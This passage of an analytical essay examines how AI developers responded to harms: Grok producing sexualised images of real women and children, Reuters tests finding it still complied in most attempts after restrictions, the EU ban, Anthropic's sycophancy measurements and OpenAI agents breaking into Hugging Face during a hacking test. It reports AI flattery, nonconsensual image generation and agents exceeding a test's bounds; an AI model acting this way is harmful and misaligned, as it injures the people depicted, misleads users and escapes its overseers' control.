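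The harm from Grok, xAI's chatbot, was much easier to see, because Grok posted many of the images publicly on X, the social network that Elon Musk also controls. In May 2025 journalists reported that users were asking Grok to undress women in photographs. In August a reporter for The Verge found that the "spicy" setting of its video generator produced nude clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity.

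xAI nevertheless made it easier to alter other people's photographs. In late December 2025 X users could ask Grok to edit a picture that someone else had posted, and many asked it to put women, and sometimes children, in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. It calculated these totals from a sample of 20,000 images, so they are approximate, and the number for children depends on judging age from a picture.

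Musk at first said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, which put the responsibility on users. On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this made creating unlawful images a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. Two days later X said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers.

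The restriction was supposed to end the practice but was only partly effective. Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person had not agreed. It produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) in mid-January and in 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. The reporters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the same flood of images, so xAI had reduced what the public could see by more than it had reduced what the model would produce.

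Both companies had press reports to act on months before the scandal, and both made their main concessions within about three weeks of it. Meta faced bad publicity, lawsuits and possible future regulation. xAI was under stronger pressure, having already lost access to two countries and risking the loss of more, but it did less. This may be because Musk had advertised Grok as less restricted than its competitors, so refusing requests went against what made it distinctive. This is a guess, and a shortage of safety staff could also explain the weak fix.

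### A ban in Europe

The European Union has since made preventing this harm a legal duty. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a July amendment to the AI Act bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. After that date, a developer that ignores a complaint about such images may be breaking the law as well as misjudging its priorities, so someone in the company, probably a lawyer, will have to take responsibility for the problem.

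The same law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028, even though bias in hiring is an older concern than photographs undressed by AI and companies have had longer to prepare for rules on it. Banning the photographs is easier because few people defend them, they are easy to recognise, and officials don't have to decide how much unfairness to allow. Emotional dependence is closer to bias in these respects, so the ban is weak evidence that a similar rule on dependence would follow.

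The ban had not taken effect by October 2026, so it is too early to say what it will change. Researchers could repeat the Reuters test in Europe and in a country without such a law, before and after December. If refusals increase only in Europe, the law is probably the cause, and the developer has learned little more than where the rule applies. If they increase everywhere, the developer may have changed the model itself. The recall studies suggest that companies learn less from changes they are forced to make, but preventing the image matters more to the woman in the photograph than what the company learns.

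### Measuring without an order

At least one developer has published unflattering figures about its own model with no known order to do so. In 2026 Anthropic studied how people ask its model, Claude, for personal guidance. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the main results on his blog, in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

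The breakdown is more useful than the average. A man who asks whether his friends treat him badly gives the chatbot only his side, and if it agrees too readily, it may help him drop them. The classifier also has only his account, so it will sometimes mistake justified sympathy for flattery, or the reverse. Anthropic's rates also can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15%, because Anthropic counted flattering conversations and OpenAI counted users who seemed attached.

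The study was unprompted only in the narrow sense that Anthropic was not among the seven companies the US Federal Trade Commission ordered in September 2025 to explain how they tested companion chatbots. By 2026, the lawsuits against OpenAI had given every developer a reason to examine its own product, and Anthropic could gain customers by looking more careful than its competitors.

Flattery may also have fallen within Anthropic's core mission. Its researchers had been studying sycophancy since at least 2022 as an example of models learning to please the people who rate them, a core problem in AI safety. The company already had specialists and a method when it turned to relationships and spirituality. This is what the theory of absorptive capacity predicts. The study therefore doesn't show that developers will measure harms their researchers had no earlier interest in, such as low pay for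 data workers.

### The summer of 2026

The security incidents of summer 2026 could have undone some of this work. In July, during a test of the agents' hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing, paused work that did not meet them, and set up monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a model. This must have taken a lot of staff time, and a company in a hurry might well have moved staff from teams working on loneliness or bias.

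No known public document shows that it did. OpenAI's published tests are weak evidence that it didn't, since the first dedicated tests for under-18s appeared in August and the Astra card included them again in September. But the company may have built those tests in the spring, and a team can go on publishing for months after losing half its members. Staff numbers for each team before and after July would answer the question, as would a comparison of the tests OpenAI had planned for the autumn with those it runs.

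### Who chose the evidence

Each of these cases became public because someone chose to reveal it. OpenAI's own account of the April update is unusually frank about the testers' warning, but it doesn't name anyone who approved the launch or mention that the restored version was also too flattering. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was even shorter, and there the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers.

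Journalists filled some of these gaps, but their reporting has a different bias. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed some employees with OpenAI's approval and others who spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs. The approved employees had reason to emphasise the improvements, and people who talk to a reporter without permission have often lost an internal argument. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases show that such crises happen, but not how often, or how many of those people would have fallen ill anyway.

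Lawsuits can produce evidence that no company would volunteer, as New Mexico's case against Meta did. But lawyers quote the messages that help their side, so a complaint is unlikely to include a thread in which executives took the staff's advice. Lawsuits, like news reports, are also more often about sudden harms than slow ones, so the records they bring out will contain more about deaths than about emotional dependence.

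Documents from the combined proceeding in California could still answer several questions that Georgetown Law raised in 2025, such as who authorised the April update, what staff had reported beforehand and what score a model needed for release. If the cases settle early, the documents may never become public.
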